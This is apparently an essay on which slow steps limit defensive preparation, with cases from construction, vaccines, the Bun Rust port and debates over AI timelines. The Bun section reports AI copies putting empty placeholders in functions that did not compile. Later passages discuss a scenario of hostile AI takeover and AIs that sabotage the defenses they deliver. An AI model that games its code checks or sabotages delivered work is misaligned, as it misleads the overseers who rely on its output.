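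Experiments support part of this. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people free ride, or leave the paying to others, least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games, as theory predicts. This is a problem for defense because one successful vaccine design helps everyone, so every country can wait for another to pay for it. Cheap AI design reduces that temptation, but a country can still wait for someone else to pay for the trial.

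When the market doesn't put a price on defense, governments can, as the US government did for Moderna's vaccine in 2020. But Generous and colleagues describe a strong historical reluctance to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never materialize. Market prices work better where the buyer bears the losses, which may be one reason companies patched their own code so much faster than volunteers patched open-source projects.

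Courts can also change the incentives. In Varian's total-effort case, it is enough to fine whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply an amount equal to everyone else's losses. For weakest-link systems, he recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls below it pays for the others' losses. The hospital with only $2 million at stake would then have good reason to meet the standard, because it would otherwise risk paying for the other nine hospitals' $90 million in losses.

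## Which slow steps can be shortened, and which must be started early?

Whoever funds a defense can spend the money on shortening its slowest step or starting that step sooner. They can shorten a step by dividing the work among more people, beginning before the previous step ends, or finishing part of the work before the emergency. They can also change the rule that causes the wait or replace the step with a faster one.

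### Examples outside medicine

Wuhan built Huoshenshan, a 1,000-bed hospital for Covid-19 patients, in about ten days in early 2020, partly by dividing the work. Factories made standard room units while crews prepared the ground, and thousands of people worked around the clock. Planners also saved design time by adapting a hospital that Beijing had built for SARS patients in 2003. Extra workers helped because the rooms were nearly identical and crews could assemble many at once. Adding workers would have helped less with one complicated machine, for the reasons Brooks gave.

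The US War Department overlapped design and construction when it built the Pentagon. Construction began in September 1941, before the architects had finished the drawings, and ended about 16 months later. Overlap becomes expensive when early decisions turn out wrong. The US military started buying F-35 fighter jets in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun, and later had to modify jets it had already bought, at an estimated cost of more than a billion dollars. Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon official in charge of weapons buying, called buying them so early "acquisition malpractice". Moderna's at-risk manufacturing was a smaller gamble, because a failed trial would have wasted little beyond the doses.

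Finland has kept emergency stocks since the Cold War. In March 2020, when countries were competing for face masks, its government sent Finnish hospitals masks from those stocks, which still worked though they were years old. About two million new masks that arrived from China that spring failed the standard for hospital use. A stock therefore saves the time needed to check the goods as well as the time needed to make and ship them.

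When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. In May, parliament passed a law that let authorities skip the environmental impact assessment for some terminals, and the first one opened at Wilhelmshaven in December. The law can't explain all of that speed, because builders had driven the first piles before it took effect on June 1. Germany also leased a ship that turns the liquid back into gas, so it didn't have to build that equipment on land. Skipping the assessment meant that nobody learned in advance about any harm it would have revealed.

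Pennsylvania used an existing emergency rule when part of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia collapsed on June 11, 2023. The governor declared an emergency the next day, which let the state skip its normal bidding procedures. Crews filled the gap with lightweight glass aggregate instead of waiting for a new bridge, and the road reopened on June 23. Germany's law, by contrast, took effect about three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Governments can write emergency rules before a crisis, as Congress had done for emergency vaccine authorization.

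### Rewriting software instead of patching it

Many security flaws are memory errors, in which a program uses memory it has already freed or writes past the end of its allotted space. The compiler for the Rust programming language rejects much of the code that causes them. Rewriting an old program in Rust could therefore replace years of finding and patching such flaws one by one, but the labor required has been the main obstacle.

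*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI removed most of that labor for one large program. Bun, which Jarred Sumner created, runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Before the rewrite, it consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Sumner has an interest in a good result, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

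He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once in groups of four. In each group, one copy wrote code, two looked for faults, and the fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

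The port took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

The copies still had coordination problems. Some ran commands that disturbed other copies' unsaved work, and some replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders. Sumner corrected both problems by changing the instructions for all the copies, including forbidding the disruptive commands, which is much faster than retraining a team.

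Writing the code was the quick part. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days and the repair of compiler errors at about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into making the program run and pass Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they work no matter which language Bun itself uses. Without them, Sumner would have had no quick way to tell whether the new program behaved like the old one.

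Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, Sumner's team found that a necessary instruction was inside a check that Rust removes from finished programs, so the feature worked in the developers' test version but failed for users.

The release took longer than the port. On July 19, 66 days after the port was finished, software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the new version was already running inside Anthropic's Claude Code but had no general release. If a human team had taken a year and then waited the same 66 days, the job would have lasted 431 days instead of 77. That is a speedup of 5.6, and an instant port would have raised it only to 6.5. This is a rough estimate, since the team may have had other reasons for waiting.

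### What the rewrite proves for critical systems

The port shows that rewriting a program no longer has to be the slow step if the program has thorough tests and an owner who can accept the result. A water plant's control software may have neither. Some of its behavior appears only when the pumps run, so engineers would have to write tests first, which requires knowing what the plant should do in every situation.

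Faults also do more harm in a power plant, where one may cause an unplanned shutdown, than in a developer's tool, where one may mean a crash and an update. Nineteen faults in 535,496 lines is about one per 28,000 lines.

A faithful copy also keeps mistakes in the design. Sumner changed the program's behavior as little as possible, so the port copied an old bug that could reach past the end of a list. When this happened, Rust stopped the program. That is better for security, because a crash gives an attacker much less than control of the machine would, but it is still a problem for an operator who needs the program running. About 4 percent of the new code is in blocks where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety, and Bun still uses libraries written in older languages.

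IFP predicted that rewritten infrastructure software would have to wait for government procurement. Sumner's port doesn't test that prediction, because he could accept the new code himself. A rewritten control program would also have to wait for the plant's yearly shutdown. But after that installation, the plant would need fewer patches, so it would wait less often.

### A larger job in the same time

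The speedup over a human team is partly hypothetical, because Sumner says he would never have stopped other work for a year to do the port by hand. Without AI, the team would have left the port undone and kept fixing bugs one at a time.

Gustafson's law measures this kind of gain, because it holds the time fixed and lets the job grow.

Suppose a national team has a year to secure the control software of water plants. It spends one month on preparation that serves every plant, such as agreeing on test methods, and 11 months analyzing one plant's code. If AI makes the analysis ten times as fast, the team can analyze ten plants in the same year. At the old speed, that would have taken 1 + 110 = 111 months, so the scaled speedup is 111/12, or 9.25. If the team had only one plant to secure, it would finish in 2.1 months instead of 12, a speedup of 5.7, as Amdahl's law predicts.

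The results differ because they are for different jobs. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the formulas also define the slow share differently. Gustafson measures it against the time the faster system takes, so here it is 1/12. Amdahl measures it against the time the whole job would have taken before, so it is 1/111. With 1/111, Amdahl's formula also gives 9.25.

The extra capacity helps defenders most when attackers can choose among many targets, since protecting one water plant quickly leaves the others vulnerable. But the calculation assumes that the single slow month covers every plant. If each plant instead needs its own month of on-site testing and the country has one qualified crew, the crew can test only 12 plants a year, even if AI could analyze 100. If the staff at each plant can do the testing, all 100 tests can run at the same time, so training local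 staff may protect more plants than better analysis would.

### Can intelligence find ways around the limits?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that slow steps limit AI at first. He asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He expects intelligence to be "initially heavily bottlenecked by the other factors of production" and then to find ways around them, though some limits, such as physical laws, would remain.

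His best example is biology, where he credits the largest advances to a small number of tools that let scientists measure or change something precisely. On this view, AI would save more time by inventing such tools than by running today's experiments faster. He expects that AI would still have to obey the law, including the legal requirements for clinical trials. He also thinks self-improving AI would speed up science less than one might expect, because the other limits would still hold.

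Some LessWrong commenters on *Machines of Loving Grace* thought Dario Amodei overestimated the limits on AI-driven progress. One argued that AI could put more intellectual labor into a bottleneck than civilization has ever spent on any topic, so nobody can be confident that there is no way around it. Another thought that humanlike robots alone could make experiments at least ten times as fast. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws are tighter constraints.

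The Bun port fits Amodei's account because it went around a slow process instead of speeding it up. Immune markers in vaccine trials also avoid a slow process, but researchers had to run a full trial first to obtain them. Ways around a limit do exist, but a defense has a deadline, and these examples don't show how soon someone will find one.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin answers a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a hostile AI covers the land with factories and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can build that quickly, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by the same date.

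He estimates that better air would cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four. Telling people as soon as they are infected would cut it by three, and a simple boost to the immune defenses of the airways by 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would leave each case infecting at most one person, and outbreaks would die out.

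That calculation depends on nearly complete coverage. If the filters and lamps reach only the buildings where half of transmission happens, Amdahl's formula gives them a factor of 1.6 instead of four. The total falls to 7.2, and each measles case would still infect between 1.7 and 2.5 people.

Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short schedule in today's world. He objects that the scenario gives enormous building power to only one side. This is a good objection, but it isn't a forecast that anyone will install the filters. He also still favors slowing the development of superhuman AI to leave more time for defense.

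### Replies to Buterin, and events since

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly AI as capable as the hostile one could prepare countermeasures in time. He doubts that such an AI would exist, because he expects power to be concentrated in a few hands by then and thinks a six-month lead may be too large to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had an AI that shared human goals.

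In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems tolerable when both installing defenses and taking over the world would require years of physical building. Who is right depends on how long the slow steps take. Suppose installing filters takes 24 months and the defenders' AI lags by six, so the filters are ready at month 30. That is soon enough against an AI that must spend 36 months building factories before it can attack. Against a biological attack that takes 12 months to prepare, the filters are 18 months late, and they would be 12 months late even without the lag.

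Two other replies concern whether anyone would build the defenses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed that people rarely build defenses in advance, and that even Covid-19 didn't lead to massive investment in them. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that in the scenario the defensive technology would have to come from AIs allied with the attacker, which could deliver poor versions or none. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the best defensive projects and treating a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo replied that people would probably disagree about whether an omission was suspicious.

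Events since 2025 support parts of Buterin's case. In AISI's tests in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack within weeks of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the two companies were close on that task. Buterin also predicted that developers would eventually use AI to find all their bugs before releasing code. Bun's developers now run automatic tests around the clock. Claude proposes fixes for the bugs the tests find, and people review the fixes. Large organizations such as Mozilla have also repaired many flaws quickly. But the volunteers behind open-source software had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

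The physical half of his argument remains untested because no AI can yet build factories or fit out buildings by itself. In the Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026, no vaccine was close to authorization after 100 days, partly because agreements to move blood samples across borders weren't in place.

### What to do before AI labor is abundant

In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasts and is now at METR, advised people to start now on the work that powerful AI will be comparatively worst at. Her main candidates are things that take a long time however clever the planner is, such as infrastructure against pandemics and stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines.

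Because of how developers train AI, Cotra expects it to propose good defenses before it can manage their production. A program runs or fails within seconds, so a model can practice millions of times. A reader can judge a proposal within minutes, but leading thousands of people and robots through a one-year plan gives a result only after a year.

Cotra counts agreement among people as one of the slow steps. An idea such as a treaty between the US and China to slow AI needs years to become familiar enough for leaders to consider it. AI could work out terms that suit both sides, but officials would still have to meet and ratify them. Cotra also wants governments to remove the rules that make it harder for them than for companies to adopt AI, since regulators might otherwise fall behind the firms they regulate.

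She also doesn't expect all thinking to become instant. A deep theoretical problem may need several insights, each depending on the one before. "Free analysis" can therefore have a critical path, because a hundred AIs can search for the next insight together but can't begin on the third before someone has found the second.

Even buying AI labor takes preparation, because companies may keep their best models to themselves during a period of rapid progress, or computing power may become very expensive. Cotra suggests that philanthropic funders should hold investments that rise in value with the price of computing. Funders may also need a faster way to approve large grants. At Coefficient Giving, where she then worked, a proposal could pass through as many as four layers of staff.

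### When to start building

Suppose a city needs a backup system for its water supply. Analysis takes 12 months and building takes 18. From month 10, AI makes analysis ten times as fast but doesn't speed up building. An attack will come at month 25.

| Plan | Analysis ends | System ready | Chance the attack comes first if its date is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, without AI | Month 12 | Month 30 | 75% |
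| Wait for AI, then start | Month 11.2 | Month 29.2 | 72% |
| Start now, use AI from month 10 | Month 10.2 | Month 28.2 | 68% |
| Start now, use AI from month 10, begin building at month 6 on a partial design | Month 10.2 | Month 24 | 50% |

The last column shows the results if the attack is equally likely to come at any moment between months 12 and 36, instead of at month 25.

Only the plan with early building finishes before month 25. Using AI when it arrives saves 1.8 months compared with not using it, and overlapping analysis and building saves another 4.2 months. Even if AI made analysis instant from month 10, the city would still finish at month 28 unless it had begun building earlier. To finish by month 25, builders have to start by month 7, before the AI arrives.

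This result assumes that AI doesn't speed up building. Cotra thinks highly capable AI might gain control of enough robots to automate much physical work within a year or two. If robots doubled the pace of construction from month 10, the city could wait for AI and still finish at month 20.2, so it would have no reason to risk a partial design. But the city can't be sure in advance that the robots will be available. If it waits until month 10 and they aren't, it will have missed the last safe starting date by three months.

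### The cost of building the wrong thing

If the finished analysis shows that the partial design won't work, the builders have to start again at month 10.2. Provided that clearing the site takes no extra time, they finish at month 28.2, just as if they had waited for the full design. The city has wasted 4.2 months of construction, which cost $42 million at $10 million a month.

Whether building early is worth the risk depends on how much an attack would cost and how likely it is. If an attack would cost $500 million and is certain to come at month 25, building early is worthwhile even when the partial design has only a 10 percent chance of being right, because the expected saving is $50 million and the expected waste is about $38 million. If the attack has only a 10 percent chance of happening, the partial design needs about a 46 percent chance of being right to justify building early.

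If the mistake first appears in final tests at month 24 and the builders have to start over, the system is ready at month 42, almost 14 months later than if they had waited for the analysis. It is therefore worth running small trials of the riskiest parts early, as Sumner did with his three files.

The city can avoid much of the risk by first building what every design needs. Suppose six of the 18 months of construction go into preparing the site, the power supply and standard pumps. Crews can do this work during the analysis, before there is a design. The other 12 months of construction begin when the analysis ends at month 10.2, so the system is ready at month 22.2, earlier than with the partial design. With the same early start but no AI, it would be ready at month 24.

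Air filters and germicidal lamps are also useful because they can work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet. A vaccine usually has to match its virus, but the factories and trial networks planned for the 100 Days Mission can serve many vaccines. General preparation can still be wrong, since filters would do little against a disease that spreads through drinking water. A city that bought them would then have less money for water treatment.
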